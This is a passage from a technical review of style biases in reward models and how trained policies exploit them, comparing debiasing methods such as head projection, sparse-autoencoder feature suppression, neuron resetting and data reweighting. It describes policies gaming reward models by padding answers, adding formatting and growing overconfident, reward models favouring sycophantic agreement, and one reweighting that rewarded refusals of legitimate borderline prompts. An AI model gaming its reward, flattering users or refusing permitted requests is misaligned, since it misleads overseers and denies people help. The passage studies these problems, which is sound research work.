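| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Training on the original scores made Qwen's answers 21 per cent longer and raised the share judged verbose by 21 percentage points, while quality barely changed. A rise in verbosity that large is unlikely to be chance. Llama changed much less. With 100 prompts, its four-point rise in verbosity and five-point rise in sycophancy could both be noise.

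The runs with the edited head used the same starting policy, prompts and schedule, yet Qwen's answers grew by only 11 words and Llama's became shorter. Most of Qwen's extra length therefore came from the original scores, not from GRPO itself, although with only one run per condition, some of the difference could be due to chance.

The quality ratings partly depend on verbosity. Claude was instructed not to reward length or formatting, but its rating scale lists padding as a reason for a middling score. Qwen's answers may have gained some substance during training that the ratings don't show because the answers were also padded.

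Liu and colleagues also tried best-of-N, with the original and edited heads choosing from the same candidates. At N = 16, the original head's picks from Qwen averaged 246 words and the edited head's averaged 221. Raising N from 16 to 256 lengthened the original head's picks by 19 words for Qwen and four for Llama. The experiment has no results for N = 1, and in the worked example more than half of the drift occurs before N = 16, so these figures probably miss much of the effect.

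Style affects RM-Mistral-7B's scores more than those of the leading models. Its original RM-Bench results (88.6 Easy, 67.1 Normal, 34.9 Hard) give a discernment of 0.44 and a style pull of 0.80, compared with 0.67 and 0.66 for Skywork's 2024 Llama model. Policies trained on the Skywork model's scores might drift less.

### Bold type and lists under repeated training

Zhang and colleagues traced the effect of formatting from the preference data to the trained policy. They reused the reward models from their experiment that added biased pairs to the training data, including the baseline trained without the added pairs.

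In the first experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts. A reward model ranked the answers, and Llama was then trained by DPO on the best and worst answer to each prompt. With all four reward models, including the baseline, Llama used bold type and lists more often after DPO. Bold type increased more with the reward model that had added bold pairs than with the baseline.

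The researchers conclude from the baseline's result that deleting formatted examples from the training data is not enough. That may be right for bold type, which the baseline slightly favoured, but the baseline was neutral about lists when nothing else differed. Better answers to these prompts may contain more lists, so part of the increase in lists may not be exploitation. The difference between policies trained on biased and unbiased reward models is better evidence of exploitation.

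A second experiment compared ordinary DPO, which trains on answers collected once, with iterative DPO and PPO, which train on fresh answers. The policy was a version of Llama 3 8B that used less formatting, and the reward model favoured both bold type and lists. Iterative DPO, which collects new answers from the updated policy between rounds, reached about the same level of formatting after 20,000 prompts as ordinary DPO did after 60,000, and then exceeded it. PPO also ended with more formatting than ordinary DPO.

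Fresh samples matter because the reward model can favour a format only if some answers have it and others don't. If 5 per cent of a policy's answers contain bold type, five samples will include both kinds for about 23 per cent of prompts. If 20 per cent do, that rises to about 67 per cent. Each round of training that makes bold type more common therefore gives the next round more chances to reward it. Zhang and colleagues report that best-of-N sampling also exploits the format preferences.

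### Does Hard accuracy predict a policy's style?

If style preferences pass from the reward model to the policy, reward models with higher Hard accuracy should produce policies that depend less on style. RM-Bench (Liu et al.) tested this with the four Tülu reward models and the policies trained on them by PPO. It compared each policy's rating on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated chat benchmark, before and after adjusting for length and Markdown. A large drop after the adjustment means that much of the policy's original rating came from style.

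Policies lost less when their reward models had higher Hard accuracy in chat. Liu and colleagues call the improvement significant, but four policies are too few to establish much. Even a perfect match to the predicted order would occur by chance one time in 24. A linear correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test.

Each reward model was also trained on a different dataset, so the models differed in more than their attention to style. A single unusual dataset could account for much of the trend. The result agrees with the controlled experiments on bold type and lists, which are stronger evidence that the preferences carry over. The trend is too weak to predict how much a policy's style would improve if Hard accuracy rose by, say, ten points.

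### Training on a top-ranked Skywork model

Lamparth and colleagues used V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a far better judge on RM-Bench than the reward models in the earlier experiments. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, with β = 0.02 and groups of four answers, and subtracted a length penalty from the score:

reward = score − λ × (tokens / 100)

They ran λ = 0, 4 and 8 with four random seeds each. TriviaQA consists of short factual questions. The policy answered each one and stated the probability that its answer was right. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the stated probabilities are uninformative. The last row shows how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it.

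| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the Skywork scores alone (the λ = 0 column), answers became 6 per cent longer, confidence and accuracy did not change, and the policy abandoned correct answers slightly less often. These changes were much milder than Qwen's drift under RM-Mistral-7B.

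However, the run was a weak test of length because training answers were limited to 256 tokens. They averaged about 200, so many probably reached the limit. A reward model is likely to give a low score to an answer that breaks off mid-sentence, which would discourage length whatever the model's length bias. The researchers also did not measure layout, hedging in ordinary answers, or invented detail, which V2-Llama-3.1-8B rewards in static tests.

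A fuller experiment would train the same policy separately with each of several top-ranked reward models, including InternLM's, and allow long answers. It would measure length, formatting, tone and false statements before and after training, and check correctness independently of the reward model. Adding a reward model built to have strong style preferences would show whether the training was long enough for a bias to appear.

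### When a length penalty lowers accuracy

The columns with a penalty show the paper's main result. At λ = 8, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. MMLU accuracy held steady, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points and stated confidence rose by four. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Once the penalty blocks one way of raising the score, training pushes harder on other features that raise it, in this case confidence. Plausibly, hedges take up words, so a policy penalised for length drops them, and this reward model scores direct answers higher anyway.

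The penalty clearly did harm, since accuracy was unchanged without it. The evidence that pressure shifted to confidence is weaker. The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened from 24 points to 43, but falling accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points. The policy became more overconfident mainly because it made more mistakes and its confidence did not fall. The researchers did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change, or whether the trained policy refused more questions.

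The penalty was also large. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens raises the score by 2.7 points, slightly more than this reward model gives for adding invented details. The reward model has only a modest preference for long answers, so the penalty may have created a preference for short answers more than it removed the existing bias. Results also varied widely between the λ = 8 runs. The 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 29 to 52 per cent, far wider than the choice of 1,000 questions would explain. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were in the same direction but not clearly distinguishable from noise.

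### Why a fixed test set cannot tell success from substitution

Lamparth and colleagues distinguish these outcomes by how the policy changes after a correction. In a success, true quality rises and no other irrelevant feature changes. In substitution, another irrelevant feature changes and quality does not improve. In overcorrection, quality falls but no other irrelevant feature changes. By these definitions, the λ = 8 result would count as overcorrection if confidence had not risen by four points.

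They prove that no measurement on a fixed set of test answers can always separate the outcomes, even if the tester knows each answer's true quality. The proof uses a simple case in which answers have three numerical features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. These features are uncorrelated in the test answers. Only quality matters, but the reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length from the sum.

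In a policy's own answers, the features may be correlated. Removing the reward for length then also changes whatever accompanies length. If a is the correlation between length and confidence, and c the correlation between length and quality, the correction changes the trained policy's averages by

change in confidence = −a / β

change in quality = −c / β

Four starting policies give four different results. In the third row, δ is a small positive number.

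| a | c | Confidence | Quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −½ | unchanged | rises | success |
| ½ | −½ | falls | rises | success with a side effect |
| ½ | δ | falls | falls slightly | substitution |
| 0 | ½ | unchanged | falls | overcorrection |

The rows differ only in the policy. They use the same test answers, reward model and correction, so their test scores are identical.

The definition of substitution covers any change in another irrelevant feature, which is broader than the name suggests. In the third row confidence falls, so the reward has not pushed the policy towards confidence. To match the training experiment, longer answers would have to be less confident, which is plausible if they contain more hedges. Setting a to −½ makes confidence rise, and the proof still holds.

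The theorem shows that misleading cases exist but not how common they are, so test accuracy can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results. The proof also applies only when the test answers differ from the policy's own. If the test answers come from the starting policy and β is known, a tester can weight each one by exp(score / β) to estimate the trained policy's averages, though the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

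Lamparth and colleagues' remedy is to train or select with both the original and the corrected scores, then compare true quality and a list of other features. This separates the outcomes almost by definition, but only for the listed features, so a policy could still shift to a behavior that nobody measured.

Lamparth and colleagues applied the length calibration that almost eliminated the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval to best-of-64 selection among answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama. With V2-Qwen3-8B, the calibrated picks had a length-adjusted win rate of only 48.2 per cent against the original picks. With the Allen Institute's model, the accuracy of the selected GSM8K solutions fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent. V2-Llama-3.1-8B's results barely changed on either test. The losses are small, but the pooled correlation alone would have made the calibration look successful for all three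 models.

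## Methods for removing style preferences, and their costs

A length penalty or calibration adjusts the score after the reward model produces it. Other methods change the reward model itself, by editing its internal representation or reward head, or by retraining it on altered training pairs.

A repair that only removes a style preference can gain a limited amount, because the formulas for discernment and style pull make Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy equal when style pull is zero. Skywork's 2024 Llama model scored 74.7 on Normal and 46.6 on Hard, so removing its preference completely would raise Hard to about 75 and lower Easy to the same level. If Hard ends up well above Normal, the repair has gone too far and the model now prefers plain answers.

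### Removing a direction from the last layer

Fein and colleagues start with two groups of answers that differ in one feature, such as hedged and direct versions of the same statements. They average the internal representation h over each group, take the difference between the averages, and scale it to length 1. The result, p, is a difference-of-means probe:

p = (mean h with the feature − mean h without it) / length of that difference

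They then subtract part or all of each answer's component along p before the reward head reads it, an operation called null-space projection:

h_new = h − α (p · h) p

With α = 1, nothing along p is left. Because the head is linear, this is equivalent to leaving h alone and changing the head's weights:

w_new = w − α (w · p) p

Suppose w · p is 0.3, and a long answer has a component of 6 along the length direction while a short one has 2. The length direction then gives the long answer a lead of 0.3 × (6 − 2) = 1.2 points. Setting α to 1 removes this lead, and setting it to 1.5 turns it into a deficit of 0.6 points.

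At α = 1, the average score gap between the two groups used to build p becomes exactly zero, but gaps on individual questions remain. For hedging, the remaining gaps varied with whether the model had ranked the answers correctly. Before the projection, V2-Llama-3.1-8B preferred the direct version of a correct answer on almost every MMLU question, whether or not it had ranked the answers correctly. Afterwards, it preferred the direct version on 65.4 per cent of the questions it had ranked correctly and 33.7 per cent of those it had ranked wrongly. The difference was smaller in school mathematics, at 59.9 and 50.8 per cent. On MMLU, the model's average penalty for hedging a correct answer fell from 27.1 points to 0.8.

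The right strength depends on the model. For the test with confidence labels, Fein and colleagues built a probe for each label and tried several values of α. The table gives the correlation between the label a model prefers and whether it ranked the answers correctly.

| Reward model | No projection | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
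| V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |

Full projection doubles the correlation for V2-Qwen3-8B but reduces it by almost two thirds for V2-Llama-3.1-8B. At α = 1.5, the labels carry almost no information in any of the four models. A developer would need questions with known answers to choose α. The best value in each row is slightly inflated because the researchers compared the settings on the same questions.

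### Side effects that accuracy does not show

Removing the length direction lowered average RewardBench 2 accuracy across the five models from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. Fein and colleagues do not consider this a meaningful loss because it is within a margin of five points. That margin is generous, since the top five models on the leaderboard are only about five points apart. The Skywork models' accuracy changed little, and the two with 8 billion parameters changed by 0.1 points or less. Most of the average loss came from DeBERTa and the Allen Institute's model.

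Removing a style preference can change the size of the scores much more than their order. For one V2 model, removing the hedging direction shrank the average gap between chosen and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2. Best-of-N results would hardly change if the order stayed the same. In reinforcement learning that doesn't rescale the rewards, shrinking every gap to a quarter has the same effect as quadrupling the penalty coefficient β, so a developer who swapped in the edited model without retuning β would get a policy that stays closer to the starting model.

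A probe built in one domain can also worsen bias in another. The length probe from school mathematics corrects a tendency to mark down padded solutions, so it raises the scores of long answers. On RewardBench 2, where scores already rose with length, it increased the pooled correlation between length and score from 0.267 to 0.305 for V2-Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.369 to 0.441 for the Allen Institute's model.

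For best-of-64 selection on AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built a new probe from 293 separate prompts, using the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each. The probe reduced the mean absolute correlation between length and reward within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04. With the probe, the answers selected by the three Skywork models won 51.5 to 51.8 per cent of length-adjusted comparisons against the same models' original selections, while those selected by the Allen Institute's model won only 46.2 per cent.

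On school mathematics, where correctness is easy to check, the average accuracy of the selected solutions rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. DeBERTa accounts for all of that gain. No Skywork model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points, which is unsurprising because their scores already had almost no correlation with length among solutions to the same problem.

### Agreement and familiar writing

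Projection works badly for removing a bias towards agreeing with the user. On BigBench, it cut V2-Qwen3-8B's rate of adopting wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent, but the rate of adopting correct suggestions when the model had been wrong also fell, from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. In school mathematics, projection made the Allen Institute's model worse on both measures, raising the first rate from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent and lowering the second from 96.3 to 27.6 per cent.

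Fein and colleagues looked for the reason by training a simple classifier on the internal representations. They report its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier separated hedged from direct answers with an AUC of 0.87, which dropped to 0.52 after the researchers removed one direction from the representations. It separated harmful from helpful agreement with an AUC of only 0.61 before any removal.

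That low figure makes sense because a reward model has to detect whether the user is right to tell the two kinds of agreement apart, and helpful agreement matters most on questions where the model's own choice was wrong. A projection adds no information about whether the user is right, so it can only reduce the influence of the user's view on the model's scores.

The researchers also class the preference for familiar model writing as resistant, arguing that the signal is mixed up with content and varies by prompt, but their classifier results are less clear-cut. Removing one direction lowered the AUC for writing style to about 0.54 in four of the five models, close to the results for hedging. Only V2-Llama-3.1-8B kept much of the signal, with its AUC falling from 0.67 to 0.62. An experiment is still needed to test whether rewards correlate with how typical an answer is of a particular language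 model after that removal.

### Choosing edits for each dataset

BIASREDUCER also edits the reward head, but it chooses what to remove separately for each dataset. Liu and colleagues define seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

1. A small encoder learns to detect the attributes from the internal representations of Skywork's first-generation preference pairs. Text measurements, such as word counts, and controlled rewrites tie one of the encoder's outputs, z, to each attribute.
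2. For each attribute, the program computes C, the covariance between h and z over the training answers, and edits the head:

   w_new = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

The program picks the λ that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs by more than two points. Given a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward varies with z and, separately, by how much each edit would change the scores. It adds the two ranks and applies either the top edit or up to four edits together. This step uses the answers and their scores, but not the labels.

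If p is C scaled to length 1, the edit formula is the same as Fein and colleagues' projection, with λ in place of α. The two methods differ only in how they find the direction and set the strength.

With up to four edits, accuracy over five reward models rose by an average of 8.3 points on RM-Bench Hard, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. These are the results for the Skywork and InternLM models:

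| Test | V2-Qwen3-1.7B, original | Edited | InternLM2-7B, original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 60.0 | 66.9 | 58.3 | 63.9 |
| RM-Bench Hard, chat only | 31.5 | 44.4 | 19.1 | 39.9 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 22.9 | 39.7 | 50.7 | 69.6 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 73.9 | 75.6 | 57.8 | 63.7 |

The largest gains are the hardest to interpret, because any shift towards shorter answers raises a model's score on Arena-StyleConflict. For V2-Qwen3-1.7B on this test, the program applied the length edit with λ = 1.5, which removes the preference and adds one half as strong in the opposite direction. After editing, InternLM2-7B chose the longer answer in only 30 per cent of pairs. Some of the 18-point gain may therefore be overcorrection.

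The RM-Bench results have a milder form of the same problem, because the paper reports only Hard accuracy. Easy and Normal scores would show whether the edits reduced the model's style bias, improved its ability to recognize correct answers, or reversed its style preference. V2-Qwen3-1.7B's Hard score could have risen without a reversal, since Skywork reports a Normal score of 83.4, far above the Hard score after editing.

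Choosing an edit for each benchmark helps on some benchmarks more than others. On RM-Bench Hard, an edit chosen for that benchmark gained 6.2 points, slightly less than the 6.6 from a single edit picked in advance on Skywork's data. On Arena-StyleConflict, the edit chosen for the benchmark gained 15.7 points, compared with 10.1 for the one picked in advance.

The attribute names may also be unreliable. Liu and colleagues retrained the encoder without the text measurements, and for V2-Qwen3-1.7B the average correlation between each output and its attribute fell from 0.52 to 0.18. Edits from this encoder still gained 10.2 points on RM-Bench Hard, compared with 7.0 for the full method, though they did worse on Arena-StyleConflict. An edit labelled "sycophancy" may therefore raise Hard accuracy for reasons that have little to do with sycophancy.

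### Switching off formatting features

Further back in the network, formatting may be easier to separate from meaning. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, look for it with a sparse autoencoder. This is a pair of small networks: an encoder turns a hidden state into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from the list. Training minimises

‖h − decoder(f)‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of f)

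where f is the list. The second term keeps f sparse, which encourages each entry, called a feature, to respond to something specific. One feature in the fourth layer of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, responds to the asterisks that mark bold type.

Sun and colleagues used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the base Llama model, so their method involves no further training. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text. The researchers then picked the ten features whose activation increased most under Markdown, relative to how much that increase varied between pairs. When the reward model scores an answer, the program sets those features to zero and passes the rebuilt hidden state to the next layer.

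For comparison, they also computed the average difference between Markdown and plain hidden states and subtracted it at each layer. These are the results on RM-Bench for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, with discernment and style pull estimated as before:

| Version | Easy | Normal | Hard | Discernment | Style pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| SteerRM | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
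| Average difference subtracted | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 | 0.10 | −0.85 |

SteerRM removed about a third of the style preference with almost no loss of discernment. Removing all of it would be surprising, because RM-Bench's styles also differ in length and content, which the ten features were not meant to capture.

The reward model in the last row is by far the worst, but anyone choosing by the Hard column alone would pick it, because its Hard score is the highest by a wide margin. Its scores barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and they strongly favor plain answers.

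Sun and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that debiasing requires a sparse decomposition. They subtract the same vector from every answer, with or without Markdown, whereas a projection removes only as much of that direction as each answer contains. Fein and colleagues' projection at the last layer needed no autoencoder and barely reduced the Skywork models' accuracy.

Rebuilding the hidden state also changed scores even with all features on, by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 points in the ten layers that the researchers considered. The cleanest baseline for SteerRM is therefore a model with rebuilt hidden states and all features on, rather than the untouched model.

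The features carry over to other Llama reward models, but the side effects are larger. Using the features found on Skywork's model raised the Hard accuracy of the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 reward model from 33.9 to 62.3 but lowered its Normal accuracy from 73.8 to 63.4. That model apparently relied partly on the same features to judge content.

### Resetting individual neurons

CIRM, published in April 2026, identifies individual neurons that track style. Shinoda and colleagues took 500 examples from RewardBench and measured five properties of each answer: its length in characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type, and how much of its wording appears in the prompt. They then found the neurons whose activity had the strongest positive or negative rank correlation with each property. At scoring time, the program replaces the values of these neurons, fewer than 2 per cent of the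 total, with their medians, so they no longer vary between answers.

The researchers tested two models, neither of them from Skywork or InternLM. The table compares CIRM's RM-Bench results with those of a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character and of the length regression from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*.

| Model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Discernment | Style pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
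| GRM-2B | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| | CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| | Length regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| | CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| | Length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 0.65 | −0.30 |

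Shinoda and colleagues present CIRM as avoiding the usual trade-off between Easy and Hard accuracy, which it does mostly by changing very little. Successfully removing a style preference lowers Easy accuracy, because the model loses the correct answers it got from style rather than content. The crude length penalty reduced the style preference more than CIRM did for both models, and FsfairX's Normal accuracy rose slightly.

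The regression's effect varied by model. It left GRM-2B almost neutral between styles but gave FsfairX a clear preference for plain answers.

Policies trained on the corrected scores followed the same pattern. When Llama 3 8B was trained with DPO on preference pairs labelled using uncorrected FsfairX scores, its answers averaged 2,368 characters. CIRM reduced the average only to 2,345, while the length penalty reduced it to 1,881. CIRM raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval from 49.7 to 51.2 per cent, while the penalty lowered it to 46.9. After adjustment for length, however, the win rate was higher with the penalty, at 44.0 per cent compared with 39.5 for CIRM.

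### Reweighting Skywork's preference pairs

The method in *Patterning in Practice* leaves the finished network alone and works on its training data, without collecting any new pairs. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's first-generation collection, then estimated how each of 74,508 pairs affected the model's loss on RM-Bench. They sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained network that still fitted the training data reasonably well. For each copy, they measured the loss on every training pair and on each RM-Bench split. The susceptibility of a split to pair j is

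χ = −Cov(loss on the split, loss on pair j − average training loss)

If the copies that fit pair j unusually well tend to do badly on Hard, the covariance is negative and χ is positive, so giving that pair more weight should raise the Hard loss. The weight for each pair is then

weight_j = 1 + c × (χ⁺ t)_j

Here t lists the desired changes in loss, and c sets the overall strength. The pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities, χ⁺, gives the smallest reweighting that should produce those changes. The researchers chose t = (2, −1, −2) for Easy, Normal and Hard, to make the model worse on Easy and better on the other two. About 5 per cent of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They then retrained the model on the weighted pairs.

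Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard but fell by 14.0 on Easy and 1.5 on Normal. A second version set a separate target for each of the three splits in each of five domains, 15 in all. The figures in the table are averages over five training runs. "Borderline" prompts sound alarming but deserve an answer.

| Domain | Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Discernment | Style pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
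| All | Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| | Three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| | Fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Chat | Equal | 90.5 | 73.2 | 29.9 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| | Three targets | 65.5 | 74.3 | 65.9 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| | Fifteen targets | 88.5 | 77.7 | 42.0 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Borderline | Equal | 96.3 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 1.42 | 0.56 |
| | Three targets | 52.2 | 75.4 | 89.1 | 0.69 | −0.59 |
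| | Fifteen targets | 94.6 | 93.2 | 84.7 | 1.49 | 0.29 |

With three targets, reweighting cuts the overall style preference by about two thirds, but discernment stays near 0.5. This is clearest in chat, where style no longer matters but the model is barely better at spotting the wrong answer.

With fifteen targets, however, Normal accuracy on chat rose by 4.5 points and Hard accuracy by 12.1, so the model became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones of the same style, even though most of its style preference remained. Skywork's curated V2 data raised both scores by much more. For a developer who wants accurate answers, a better ability to recognize correct answers is more useful than an equal gain in Hard accuracy from style neutrality, because it also helps when the candidates are similar in style.

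The averages hide differences between types of prompt. On borderline prompts, the three-target version developed a strong preference for the plainer answer and lost half its ability to tell better answers from worse ones. On code, its scores moved by less than a point, so the method had little effect there.

Wang and colleagues traced the failure to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Reweighting against length had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and swapped the labels on more than a quarter of them, so training rewarded the refusal. Setting their weights back to 1 reduced the drop in Easy accuracy on borderline prompts from 44.1 points to 13.3, and overall Hard accuracy still rose by 14.6 points. With a projection or a neuron edit, there is no comparable list of examples to inspect when something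 goes wrong.

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips, and each new target requires another training run. Within the Gemma family, the same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 for the 27-billion-parameter one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

### Adding pairs that break the association

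Counterfactual augmentation adds new pairs to the training data so that style stops predicting the label. RRM (2025) makes them from answers already in the dataset, for instance by pairing an answer with one written for a different prompt. CROME (2026) uses synthetic counterfactual answers and is designed to avoid naming the unwanted features in advance. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* fine-tuned a reward model on synthetic contrasting pairs for the five features it studied. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and its RewardBench accuracy held up.

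How the added pairs are labelled matters. Take the earlier model that can detect only length, trained on data in which the longer answer wins 63.1 per cent of the time. Adding 26 pairs in which the longer answer loses for every 100 original pairs brings its share of wins down to one half, and the best weight on length becomes zero. Adding more makes the model penalise length. Labelling the new pairs as ties avoids this risk. The loss on a tie is

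−½ log σ(β) − ½ log σ(−β)

which is smallest at β = 0, so however many ties a developer adds, they pull the weight towards zero and never past it. A tie is only correct, however, if the two versions really are equally good, and a rewrite that changes length rarely guarantees that.

In the BIASREDUCER paper, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned released reward models using two approaches, RRM-like training and training on counterfactual pairs for their seven attributes. The RRM-like training raised V2-Qwen3-1.7B from 60.0 to 65.3 on RM-Bench Hard and from 73.9 to 77.3 on JudgeBiasBench, where it beat their own method. The counterfactual pairs helped less and lowered InternLM2-7B's accuracy on RM-Bench Hard from 58.3 to 57.4. Both approaches were applied to finished models, so these results may understate what the original procedures achieve when training from scratch.

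### Testing a repair on the benchmark that shaped it

Most of these methods use the same benchmark to build the repair and to measure it. CIRM's developers used some RewardBench examples to choose which neurons to reset and how many, then tested on the rest. BIASREDUCER uses the test answers, without their labels, to determine what to edit. Patterning has the most overlap, because the RM-Bench losses define its target and the researchers tried several targets and strengths before settling on one. They also consulted RewardBench 2 while choosing, so it is not a fully independent check either.

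In SteerRM, Skywork's 2024 Llama model gained 9.2 points on Hard when the features to suppress were found on separate synthetic pairs, and 13.2 when they were found on RM-Bench's own Markdown and plain answers. Those answers differ in content as well as markup, so part of the extra gain may come from suppressing features that respond to detail.

Patterning's two versions suggest the same problem. The version with fifteen targets fits RM-Bench more closely than the one with three, and its average score there rose from 0.4 points below the unweighted model to 1.7 above it, but the loss on RewardBench 2 grew from 1.4 points to 4.3. Repeating the training five times, as Wang and colleagues did, rules out a lucky run, but the correction could still be specific to one benchmark's prompts. A stricter test would build the weights from some of RM-Bench's domains, measure the result on the others,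 and leave a second benchmark unused until the end.
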